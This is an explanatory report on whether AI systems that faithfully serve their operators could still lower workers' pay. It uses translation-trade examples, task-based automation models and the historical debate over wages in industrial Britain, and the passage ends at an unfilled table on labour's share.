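# Can AI that does what its operators want still make workers poorer? The evidence of early industrial Britain

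## What are intent alignment and immiseration?

An AI system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, wants it to do. Immiseration is an absolute fall in workers' real income, so that their pay buys less than it used to. The first term comes from AI safety research and the second from old arguments about capitalism and the working class. A machine can do what its operator wants while the people who used to do its work earn less. Whether that could happen to workers in general, and for decades, depends partly on the technology and partly on how an economy divides what it produces. Economists studying this question often look to Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where, on some estimates, machines raised output long before they raised pay much.

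### A case from the translation trade

Petr Čermoch is a freelancer who translates television subtitles from English into Czech for agencies. He told Sarah O'Connor, for the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video. The agency then switched to having software produce the translation and a freelancer correct it, and cut the rate to $1.50. The agency wanted usable subtitles for less money and got them, and nothing in the account suggests that the software deceived anyone or pursued goals of its own.

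A lower rate per minute does not necessarily mean lower pay. At $1.50, a translator has to get through three and a third minutes of video in the time one minute used to take, or earn less per hour. The translators O'Connor interviewed doubted that careful correction is nearly that fast, and one thought it two or three times harder than translating from scratch. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed freelancers in Belgium and found that agencies there paid on average €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for correcting machine output. The few who quoted agencies an hourly rate reported much closer figures, €35.40 for translation and €33.04 for correction, but those averages come from only five and seven people, respectively.

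Earnings also depend on how much work there is. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Qiao and colleagues, who treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. Freelance translators completed fewer jobs afterwards and their average earnings fell, while web developers completed more and earned more. However, in a 2024 survey of translators cited by Girletti and Lefer, about 70 per cent of some 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said that their rates had held steady or gone up. Still, earnings have clearly fallen in the worst-hit parts of the trade, and software that better did what its operators wanted would not have prevented this.

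### What counts as intent alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The AI considered here meets that definition. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

An AI can be intent-aligned and still fail to do what its operator wants. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the operator, H, wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect, and still be aligned. If an AI, A, buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is aligned but mistaken. More knowledge would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

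The aim need not be a good one either. Christiano separated the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, and used "alignment" only for the first, which he thought more urgent. His definition specifies whose wishes count but not what they must be, so if H wants a smaller wage bill, an aligned system tries to make it smaller. The translators' loss is not the sort of error that Christiano allows for, since an agency that cuts its rates knows that it is paying translators less. A system with perfect knowledge of the agency's wishes would still help it cut them. An aligned system should also ask when it is unsure what H wants, but it would ask the agency, not Čermoch.

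Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try, and even less clear what it means for a person to want something. He doubted that the word applies at all to very simple systems, and a bare translation engine is probably close to being too simple. A general assistant that takes the agency's brief, drafts the subtitles and asks about house style would be a clearer example, and the economics would be the same.

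People sometimes use the term without separating the operator from everybody else. In the 2021 interview, for example, Christiano spoke of systems trying to do what "we" want. The 2018 wording has a single H, which is more useful for questions about pay because the person who loses the work is usually someone other than H. In the 2021 interview, Christiano also expected AI to make human labour "essentially obsolete" at some point. He based that forecast on how capable and cheap the systems would become, not on misalignment.

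### Who the operator is at work

In a workplace, the operator is normally the employer or a firm that buys the work from outside. The company that built the model sets outer limits, and within them the model serves the customer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that the company wants its models to follow, made up of OpenAI, the developers who build products on its models, and users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. A translation agency that wanted help halving its freelance budget could presumably expect the same.

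Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a slightly different distinction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) separates "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. (Its "operator" is narrower than the one in this report, and means a business or developer building on Anthropic's platform, as opposed to a user of the resulting product.) It also ranks being broadly ethical above being helpful, so Claude is not meant to simply do whatever the paying customer wants. But giving weight to someone's interests is much weaker than acting on their behalf, and a freelancer whose contract lapses is unlikely to appear in the conversation.

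Sometimes the worker is the operator. A freelancer who uses a translation engine on a job for her own client, at an unchanged price per word, keeps the time she saves, at least until the client or a competitor finds out. Girletti and Lefer cite survey evidence that more freelancers are using machine translation independently. When clients order the correction of machine output as a service, however, they usually go through an agency. Of the 70 Belgian freelancers who described such work, 80 per cent did it for agencies and 16 per cent for direct clients. The same software can therefore raise or lower a translator's income, depending on who runs it and who sets the price.

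### Three ways of losing out

People who say that workers lost out from a technology may mean different things. They may mean that pay fell, so workers could buy less than before. This is immiseration in the strict sense. They may mean that pay stood still while output grew, so workers were no poorer but got none of the gain. Or they may mean that pay rose more slowly than output, so workers were better off but had a smaller share of the total, which is a relative loss.

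Writers on the industrial revolution have often failed to distinguish stagnation from immiseration. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, points out that Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay constant as capitalism developed, though Ricardo and Malthus attributed this to population growth and Marx to labour-saving technology. They were predicting stagnation, which is grim for people who start near subsistence but is different from becoming poorer.

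It also matters which workers we mean. If subtitlers' pay falls, subtitlers are poorer, but everyone who watches foreign television may be slightly better off because subtitles are cheaper. Workers in one trade can therefore become poorer while the average worker becomes better off. The translation case shows that aligned software can coincide with losses for a particular group, which would surprise few economists. The harder question is whether the average worker could lose.

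### Measuring pay

A real wage is money pay adjusted for prices, and it can depend heavily on which prices one uses. The consumption wage is money pay divided by the prices of what workers buy, and it measures their standard of living. The product wage is money pay divided by the prices of everything the economy produces, and it measures how much of that output an employer gives in exchange for a worker's labour.

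The two diverge when the things workers make get cheaper relative to the things they consume. Crafts (2020), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, explains that this happened in Britain, an open economy that sold cotton cloth abroad at rapidly falling prices. He cites an index of the terms of trade, the amount of imports a given quantity of exports will buy, which fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. A cotton worker's pay could therefore rise when measured in cloth but barely change when measured in bread.

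The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to pay for work. Write *w* for average money pay, *L* for the number of workers, *p* for the price level of the economy's output and *Y* for the quantity of output. Then:

labour share = (*w* × *L*) ÷ (*p* × *Y*) = (*w* ÷ *p*) ÷ (*Y* ÷ *L*)

Here *w* ÷ *p* is the average product wage and *Y* ÷ *L* is output per worker. Rearranging gives an identity that any account of technology and pay has to respect:

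**average product wage = labour share × output per worker**

It is true by definition, so it cannot explain why pay changed, but it does show what else must have changed with pay. Suppose labour initially receives 60 per cent of income, and new machines then raise output per worker by half.

| Average product wage | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 36% |
| Stands still | 40% |
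| Rises by 25% | 50% |
| Rises by 50%, in step with output | 60% |

For the average product wage to fall in this economy, labour has to lose more than a third of its share. Allen, who gives one of the darker accounts of the period, estimated that the British labour share fell by only about a sixth, from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around one half by the middle of the nineteenth. A modest change in how income is divided is enough to cause relative losses, but immiseration during strong growth requires either a drastic change or a rise in the relative price of the things workers buy.

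Workers can gain nothing even when the labour share is unchanged, because the consumption wage equals the product wage multiplied by the ratio of output prices to the prices workers pay. If output per worker and the product wage both rise by 20 per cent, the labour share stays the same. But if the prices workers pay also rise by 20 per cent relative to output prices, their pay buys exactly what it bought before.

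The identity also uses averages over employed workers only. If a tenth of workers lose their jobs and everyone else's pay stays the same, the average product wage doesn't change, even though workers as a group have lost a tenth of their income.

### How easily machines replace people

Changes in the labour share depend largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily capital (machines, buildings, software) can replace labour. Suppose labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to machines, either because pay has risen or because machines have become cheaper. Firms will then want more machines per worker. The elasticity is 0.5 if they raise the number of machines per worker by 5 per cent, and 2 if they raise it by 20 per cent.

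When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, firms cannot switch to capital far enough to offset the higher relative cost of labour, so labour's share of income rises. Above one, they switch so heavily that labour's share falls. At exactly one, the share does not change. Road haulage with human drivers is a low case, because a second lorry is of little use to a firm with one driver, and cheap lorries increase demand for drivers. Subtitling may now be closer to the high case. The elasticity can also change over time, as it would greatly in haulage if lorries drove themselves.

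An elasticity above one means that labour's share falls as machines become cheaper and more plentiful. Wages can still rise if output per worker grows fast enough, as the table shows.

### Why Britain

Early industrial Britain is the usual test case because it mechanised early, has a long run of data, and seems to have gone through two phases of pay. In Allen's account, output per worker pulled well ahead of real wages until about 1840, a period he named Engels' pause, and afterwards the two rose together. If that is right, the episode gives reason for both worry and hope. Crafts notes that economists worried about AI, among them Carl Benedikt Frey, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, have cited it as a warning.

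Crafts himself thinks they have misread it. Using newer estimates of output and prices, and the product wage where Allen had to rely on the consumption wage, he finds that labour's share of income changed little. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, goes further and argues that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than capitalists did. Allen rejects Clark's figures. The dispute is over whether average pay lagged, and by how much. Even in Allen's series, the average real wage stood still between 1800 and 1830 rather than fell, so the British averages bear more directly on stagnation than on immiseration in the strict sense.

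## How can a machine that serves its owner well make workers poorer?

The wage identity links average pay to output per worker and labour's share of income, but it does not explain why a new machine would reduce that share. The usual explanation starts with what an employer gains from one more worker, which can fall even while output per worker rises.

### Average and marginal output

Suppose ten people in a packing shed pack 1,000 parcels a day by hand, and nine would pack 900. The tenth worker adds 100 parcels, the same as the average output per worker. The owner then installs a line that packs 5,000 parcels a day with ten attendants and 4,950 with nine. Average output per worker has risen fivefold, to 500, but the tenth worker now adds only 50 parcels. If packing still earns the same price per parcel, the most the owner would pay to keep that worker has halved. One owner cannot set pay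 for a whole town, since workers can go elsewhere, but if most employers install similar machines, pay in the town may well fall.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the name "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that higher productivity always pulls wages up with it. Economists generally presume that average and marginal output move together, but no theorem guarantees it. They do move together under the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard textbook formula:

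*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the general level of technology. One more worker adds (1 − *a*) × *Y* ÷ *L* to output, which is a fixed fraction of average output per worker. In a competitive market, that fraction, 1 − *a*, is also labour's share of income. An invention that raises *A* therefore raises pay in step with output, but one that lets machines take over work from people may lower 1 − *a*.

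### Dividing work into tasks

In papers published in 2018 and 2019, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled what determines this fraction. They treat production as a range of tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those for which the technology exists. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. In the simplest version, every task takes an equal and fixed share of spending, so labour's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do seven of ten tasks, labour receives 70 per cent of income.

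Now suppose that machines take over two of the seven tasks. The displacement effect is the loss of work in those two tasks, which cuts labour's share to 50 per cent. The productivity effect is the increase in demand for the tasks that people still do. It occurs because firms switched to cheaper machines, which lets the economy produce more. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, demand can rise inside the industry that automates, if it grows enough, or in other industries that supply complementary products. In the late eighteenth century, for example, mechanised spinning made yarn cheap, which created a great deal of work for handloom weavers.

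The wage identity shows how large the productivity effect must be to keep pay steady. If labour's share falls from 70 to 50 per cent, output per worker must rise by 40 per cent, because 0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4. If output per worker rises by only 20 per cent, the average product wage falls by about 14 per cent, because 1.2 × 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.857.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model has a third element, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the work of telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers. New tasks raise labour's share. If two of them replace two tasks that machines used to do, labour's share in the example returns to 70 per cent, and pay ends at least 20 per cent higher than it started.

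Better machines do not always displace people. Improving software that already does a task displaces nobody from that task, so in the simple version of the model it raises output without changing labour's share.

### Why small savings are the worst case

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces harms them nearly as much as a far cheaper one would, because the displacement effect depends on how much work the machine takes over. It saves little money, though, so the productivity effect that would offset this harm is small. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

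Suppose, in the simple version of the model, that machines take over tasks worth 1 per cent of all spending, so that labour's share falls from 70 to 69 per cent, while the number of workers and the stock of machines stay the same. Output then rises by about 0.01 × ln(*h* ÷ *m*), where *h* is the cost of having people do those tasks, *m* is the cost of using machines, and ln is the natural logarithm.

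| Machine's cost as a percentage of the human cost | Output per worker | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.3% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −0.7% |
| 10% | +2.3% | +0.9% |

Average pay stays the same if the machine costs just under a quarter of what the people cost, and falls if the machine costs more than that. But a firm has reason to switch as soon as the machine is at all cheaper than the people. An AI system that serves its operator faithfully and cuts the bill by a tenth therefore benefits the operator but, on these assumptions, lowers average pay.

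Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, found a similar pattern for jobs in a simulated labour market where AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people. When AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost the same as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, even though firms dismissed nobody and only hired fewer people. Cheaper AI led firms to expand, which created work for humans too. How far firms expand depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which Fofanah had to assume, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about any real economy.

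So-so automation can also reduce output in the long run, if it takes over the work in which people learn. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model careers in which people must do a junior job before they can do a senior one. (Their title refers to lower output for the whole economy, whereas this section is about lower pay for workers.) Suppose senior tasks account for 60 per cent of output in these careers, and software then does the junior work for 5 per cent less. By their formulas, junior pay drops from 0.40 to 0.38 and senior pay rises from 0.60 to about 0.62. Lifetime pay is roughly the same, but more of it comes late, and people value money less the longer they wait for it. Some therefore choose work that needs no experience, and a generation later there are fewer senior workers.

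When Asriyan and colleagues fitted the model to robots in the United States, the savings were large enough to raise total output, including what people produce outside the labour force. However, so many people left the labour force that almost all of the growth in measured GDP disappeared. The market outcome in the model is still efficient in the economist's sense, because any policy that prevented the decline would make workers who are already senior when the software arrives worse off. Those workers get higher pay without having had lower pay as juniors.

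### When lost pay is also waste

A pecuniary externality is an effect on other people that works only through prices or wages. Suppose translators sell 1,000 minutes of subtitles a week at $5 a minute, and a rival's software forces the price down to $4. On those minutes, the translators lose $1,000 a week and their customers gain the same amount, so standard welfare economics counts the fall in price as a transfer. It counts factory smoke that dirties a laundry's sheets as waste, because the laundry has to wash them twice and nobody gains from the extra soap and water.

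The formal basis for this is the first welfare theorem. If markets are competitive and complete, and there are no externalities such as smoke, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. This is a weak standard, since an economy in which translators are destitute and film studios are rich could meet it.

Markets are complete only if people can insure in advance against anything that might happen to them, including the automation of their occupation. A young translator in 2010 would have needed a policy that paid out if software later took over subtitling, and insurers do not generally sell such policies. Without complete markets, a pecuniary externality can make an economy inefficient as well as unequal.

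Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show one way this happens. Their model begins with workers split evenly between two occupations, one of which firms can automate. Automation lowers pay in that occupation and raises it in the other, so workers in the automated occupation want to switch. But chances to switch come at random, some workers who switch spend time unemployed or retraining, and all lose some productivity because their old skills do not fully carry over. The displaced workers' income therefore drops sharply and then partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders will not lend them enough.

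Firms weigh present against future income using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who aren't short of money. Suppose $100 today is worth $150 in ten years at this rate. A displaced worker who is behind on the rent might agree to repay $300 in ten years for $100 today, but nobody will lend them the money. Slower automation partly makes up for the missing loan, because it raises displaced workers' pay early on, when they need it most, in exchange for lower income later. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could make displaced workers better off, and nobody else worse off, by combining a tax on automation with measures that influence how workers change jobs.

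The result depends on both obstacles, slow job changes and limited borrowing. If workers could change jobs at once, their loss would be permanent, with no later recovery to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could get through the bad years on credit. And if they could insure themselves before anyone knew which occupation firms would automate, the outcome would be efficient.

In a version that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to the American economy, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 per cent, reaches 7 per cent after a decade and disappears by about year 25. The tax lengthens the time until half of the automation has happened from 16 years to 22. In this version, displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, but other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall welfare gain of 0.20 per cent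 is fairly small but worth having. Beraja and Zorzi also point out that language AI tends to affect skilled, higher-paid workers who can borrow more easily, so their argument may apply less to AI than to factory robots.

### Why competing firms may automate too much

In some models from 2026, firms may automate more than is good even for themselves. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), several firms sell to a market that includes their own workers. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving on wages. The displaced worker then spends less, but other firms bear most of the lost sales.

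In a hypothetical case, ten firms each pay $100 in wages for a task that an AI system can do for $60. A firm saves $40 by automating the task. The worker loses $100 of income, recovers a quarter of it from a new job or benefits, and would have spent 80 per cent of the remaining $75 on the ten firms' products. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by $60, or $6 each. The table shows how one firm's profit changes, per task, depending on whether it and the others automate.

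| | The other nine hold back | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm holds back | 0 | −$54 |
| This firm automates | +$34 | −$20 |

Whatever the others do, each firm is $34 better off if it automates. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up $20 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leads to a worse result for all. An intent-aligned adviser to any of the ten firms would recommend automating, and the advice would be right for that firm. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which means serving the operator, from social alignment, which means taking account of everyone affected. The adviser would have direct alignment without social alignment.

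If reorganisation costs rise as firms automate more tasks, firms stop before automating everything, but they still automate more than they would if they decided together. This excess grows with the number of firms, and a monopolist avoids it because it bears the whole loss of sales. More productive AI also increases the excess, since each firm hopes to take customers from the others and none succeeds. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but they remove the incentive completely only when people cost little more than the machines. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, however, automation increases demand, and each firm captures only part of the increase, so firms automate too little.

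*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds a feedback loop to a similar argument. Weak demand squeezes profit margins, and firms respond by adopting AI faster, although new tasks for people counteract this spiral. According to the essay *marx keynes and ai*, *The AI Layoff Trap* contains an old idea from Marx, that competition forces firms into choices that harm them as a group.

The argument is weakest in its account of where the money goes. Of the $100 the worker used to earn, $60 now goes to the supplier of the AI and $40 to the firm's owners. The basic model assumes that none of this is spent on the ten firms' products. That is reasonable for a single industry, but in a whole economy money that leaves one industry usually turns up in another. The economist Brian Albrecht makes this point in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a reply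 to a fictional scenario of economic collapse by the firm Citrini Research. He argues that all output is somebody's income, and that owners either spend their income or save it, and savings can finance investment such as data centres. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers owners who spend part of their profits, and finds that this narrows the gap without closing it in the cases where the harm is greatest. But it still models only one industry, and it measures losses in money, which leaves out some of the benefit of lower prices. The paper makes a good case that competition can push automation too far in one industry, but it is much less convincing as a forecast of falling demand across an economy.

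### Cheaper goods and new demand

There is a strong argument against the idea that machines might lower average pay. Suppose competition keeps prices equal to costs, and the only costs are wages and the hire of machines. If a new method makes production cheaper, prices must fall relative to wages, or relative to the cost of hiring machines, until firms just cover their costs again. If the cost of hiring machines keeps pace with the price of goods, the whole saving must go to workers.

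The effect of so-so automation on pay depends heavily on how quickly the supply of machines, and of the savings that pay for them, can grow. In the earlier example, a machine that costs 90 per cent as much as the people it replaces lowers average pay by 1.3 per cent if the stock of machines is fixed. Firms compete for the existing machines, and the return to their owners rises by about 3.4 per cent. If manufacturers can instead supply any number of machines at an unchanged price, the same invention raises average pay by about 0.15 per cent, and one that costs a tenth as much as the people it replaces raises it by about 3.3 per cent.

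In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) give this reply using formal models. They conclude that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that it will raise the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. They say the data support that condition. Their working paper (2017) added that the technology must not weaken competition, because otherwise firms can keep the saving as profit.

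In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) explain how the gain can go to owners instead of workers. In their theory, automation raises the return on wealth, which can come at the expense of wage growth. Land may cause a similar problem, since nobody can make more of it when demand for food or housing grows.

Albrecht also argues that people should follow what he calls the saved dollar. In an essay excerpted in *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), he separates a substitution effect, in which firms use less labour for each unit of output, from a scale effect, in which lower costs lead people to buy more of that product or of something else. Most American consumer spending went on physical goods in 1929, but about two-thirds now goes on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such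 shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. This suggests that people will not simply buy more of whatever AI makes cheap.

Albrecht's evidence from software is weaker. Labour receives 67 per cent of income in the most software-intensive American industries and 55 per cent in the least. But the software-intensive industries may employ more highly paid professionals, and the comparison does not show what happened when they automated. The saved dollar helps workers only if it goes to something that people still make or do, and Albrecht accepts that this could change.

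Finally, he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively well, even if someone else does everything better. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at care. The AI can do an hour's worth of human care in six minutes, but in that time it could do ten hours' worth of human coding. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so the person should do the caring. This shows that there is useful work for people to do, but not how much they will be paid for it. If customers find AI care just as acceptable, nobody has reason to pay more for an hour of human care than the price of six minutes of the AI's time.

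## Did British workers' pay stagnate between 1770 and 1860?

In economic theory, average pay can rise or fall as machines spread, so only historical evidence can show what happened in Britain. That evidence is thin. Nobody collected national statistics on pay or output in 1800, so historians have had to reconstruct them from account books, censuses, tax returns and lists of prices. They agree that the average worker's living standard grew very slowly for a generation or more, but disagree about which generation it was, how much pay had risen by 1840, and whether labour's share of income fell.

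### Allen's estimates

According to the figures Allen used in 2009, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. The gap widened fastest between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow. As labour's share of income fell from about 60 per cent to around half, capital's share rose from 20 per cent to over 40 per cent. The rate of profit rose from near 10 per cent a year to over 20 per cent. Labour's share had returned to its earlier level by about 1900.

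Each of these numbers depends on a good deal of estimation. For output, Allen used Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates of British production for a handful of benchmark years and interpolated the years between. His figure for 1840, for example, is interpolated between the benchmarks of 1831 and 1860. For the number of workers, he used the censuses from 1801 onwards. For 1760, he assumed that the same proportion of the population worked as in 1801.

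To measure pay, Allen divided the economic historian Charles Feinstein's figures for manual workers' average money earnings by a cost-of-living index. Feinstein's own index gives the rise of 12 per cent. Allen used a version he had revised, which gives 18 per cent according to Crafts. He also added 14 per cent to pay in every year, because salaried and self-employed people earned more than manual workers. This changes the level of average pay but not its growth, as long as the better-paid groups did not become more numerous or increase their lead in pay.

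Allen calculated profits, the income of capital, by subtracting wages and land rents from total output, so any error in output becomes an error in profits. In his data for 1840, labour receives 49 per cent of income, land 12.5 per cent and capital 38.5 per cent. If true output was 5 per cent lower, and wages and rents were right, capital's share was about 35 per cent. Business records offer a partial check. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 per cent a year on their capital around 1800, and wool and worsted firms earned 12 to 16 per cent in the 1850s. The wool figures are below Allen's estimated return of 20 per cent, but about half of those firms' capital was credit to customers, and he thinks their buildings and machines earned a higher return.

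### Crafts's revision

Crafts kept Feinstein's money earnings and changed the other inputs. He first recalculated the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 by Allen's method and got 39 per cent, not 46. Newer annual estimates, published by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues in 2015, give almost the same figure, 38.4 per cent. Measured against Allen's own wage series, output per worker therefore grew about twice as fast as pay, rather than nearly four times as fast (the ratio of 46 to 12).

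He also measured pay in output prices, as the wage identity requires, where Allen had only the cost of living to go by. He then worked out labour's share in each year from its share in 1800:

share in year *t* = share in 1800 × (product wage in *t* ÷ product wage in 1800) ÷ (output per worker in *t* ÷ output per worker in 1800)

Crafts took labour's share in 1800 to be 55.8 per cent, the average for the 1790s in Allen's data. With 1770 as 100, the product wage rose from 104.2 in 1800 to 167.1 in 1860, a factor of 1.604, while output per worker rose from 113.8 to 164.1, a factor of 1.442. The formula gives a labour share for 1860 of 55.8 × 1.604 ÷ 1.442, about 62.1 per cent. Crafts printed 60.2 per cent, which is probably a slip, since his figures for the other years match the formula. On either figure, labour's share rose after 1800, whereas in Allen's data it fell to 44.4 per cent.

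The choice of prices greatly affects the estimated labour share. For 1840, the same formula gives 51.3 per cent with the consumption wage, close to Allen's 49.0, and 59.2 per cent with the product wage.

Allen had anticipated part of this objection. Prices cancel out of the labour share if one divides the wage bill in pounds by national income in pounds. When Allen did this with an older estimate of national income, labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. That fall is smaller than the one in his main series, but Crafts finds a rise. Since both men used Feinstein's money wages, they must differ mainly over how fast national income grew in pounds. The estimates by Broadberry and colleagues are more recent and more detailed, which is a reason to prefer Crafts's result, though they too are reconstructions.

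Profits rose in both accounts. In Crafts's figures, capital's share of income rose from 17.2 per cent in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. Manufacturers gained relative to landowners, and labour's share ended about where it began. That share fell from 61.0 per cent in 1770 to 55.8 per cent in 1800 before recovering. Crafts suggests that if the name "Engels' pause" fits any period, it fits the late eighteenth century, when few factories used steam power.

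Workers' living standards still rose slowly. The consumption wage, which Crafts took from Allen, was only 11.6 per cent higher in 1820 than in 1770, and it rose by 2 per cent between 1790 and 1820. Output per worker also grew slowly, by 15.9 per cent in the 50 years to 1820, so workers did not have much growth to miss out on. In a later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) argued that slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome, given how fast the population was rising.

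### Why other estimates of pay are higher

Two other estimates show real pay rising much faster than Allen's does. The table compares them with the three versions of Feinstein's earnings. Over the same period, output per worker rose by 38 or 39 per cent.

| Estimate | Whose pay | Prices | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Manual workers | Feinstein's cost of living | 12% |
| Allen | Manual workers | Allen's cost of living | 18% |
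| Crafts | Manual workers | All output | 44% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Unskilled men hired by the year | Allen's cost of living | 35% |
| Clark | Manual workers | Clark's cost of living | 46.5% |

Clark's result depends largely on his price index. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) lists the day wages that Clark collected for farm labourers alongside Allen's prices. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, the money wage rose 55 per cent, from 13.3 to 20.7 pence a day, while the cost of living by Allen's measure rose 36 per cent. Real day wages therefore rose only about 14 per cent, close to Allen's own result. The comparison with Clark's national figure is rough because these are farm wages, but it suggests that the two historians disagree more about prices than about money wages.

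Allen accepts that Clark's index is better than Feinstein's in some parts but thinks it is worse in others. He says an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He also notes that wage growth pauses even with Clark's prices, though more mildly.

Clark's claim that workers gained more than capitalists depends on slow output growth as well as fast wage growth. His estimate of national income for 1801 is much higher than the older figure of £232 million, because he thinks property owners hid more of their income from the new income tax than earlier historians had assumed. A higher starting point makes later growth look slower, and Clark estimates that output per person rose by just 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 per cent in Crafts's estimates. Clark inferred the tax evasion from rents on charity-owned land and houses. Allen replies that these were rents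 on new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars. Three writers of the time put national income between £204 million and £243 million, which also favours the older figure, so Allen's case is stronger on this point.

Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to men on annual contracts in England between 1260 and 1850, added the value of the food and lodging that many of these men received, and divided the total by the cost of living. Annual contracts show a year's income directly, whereas most wage series start from a day's pay and assume a fixed number of working days, usually 250 a year. The men's real annual income rose by about a third between the 1780s and the 1840s.

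Dividing a year's income by a day's pay gives the number of days a day labourer would have had to work to earn that income, which was 305 in the 1780s and 353 in the 1840s. The rise of about a third in yearly income therefore combines a 14 per cent rise in real pay per day with a 16 per cent rise in days of work (1.14 × 1.16 is about 1.32). Someone who had to work the extra 48 days gave up nearly seven weeks of free time a year, so they gained less than the rise in income suggests.

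The figure of 353 days also casts doubt on the series, because it leaves 12 days off a year, Sundays included. Servants who looked after animals might have worked that much, but it's hard to believe that labourers in general did. The sample is also small, with 223 payments for 1800 to 1850 and only 20 for the 1840s. Humphries and Weisdorf assume that men moved freely between daily and annual work, and that both therefore paid about the same over a year. If men on annual contracts in the 1840s were unusually well paid, their incomes overstate everyone else's gains. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer this wage series, or Clark's, to Feinstein's.

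### Who is missing from the average

A national average can stay flat while wages rise in some regions and fall in others. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that this happened in England, with real wages rising sharply in the industrialising north and falling in the previously prosperous south. Industry grew up in places that began with low wages and good mechanical skills, so the north was partly catching up. If they are right, average stagnation is a poor description of almost anyone's experience, and workers in the south suffered immiseration in the strict sense. The regional pattern is also hard to reconcile with a simple account in which machines lowered pay, since real wages fell in the region with fewer machines. Some workers in the north also lost heavily, most of all the handloom weavers.

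Some of the higher pay in growing towns may not have made workers better off. Humphries and Weisdorf cite Clark's estimate that town wages were as much as 25 per cent higher than rural wages, but that higher living costs, especially rents, cancelled most of the difference.

Women and children appear in few of the wage series. Their largest loss came early, when machines took over hand spinning. Sarah O'Connor, in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), reports research by Benjamin Schneider, a historical social scientist, showing that hand spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8 per cent of the whole population, and that machines eliminated it in a little over 50 years. Many of the women found only seasonal and insecure farm work, and some found none. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that before 1800 an unskilled man's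 wage could not support a family of five at a respectable standard, so most households needed what women and children earned. Family income can therefore fall even when men's wages stay level.

### Estimates of labour's share

Allen returned to the division of income in 2019, using social tables, in which writers of the time listed the classes of society, the number of families in each and their typical income. Labour's share of income hardly changed in his estimates. The table shows this result, as Crafts reports it, beside the other estimates.

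| Labour's share of income | About 1770 | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
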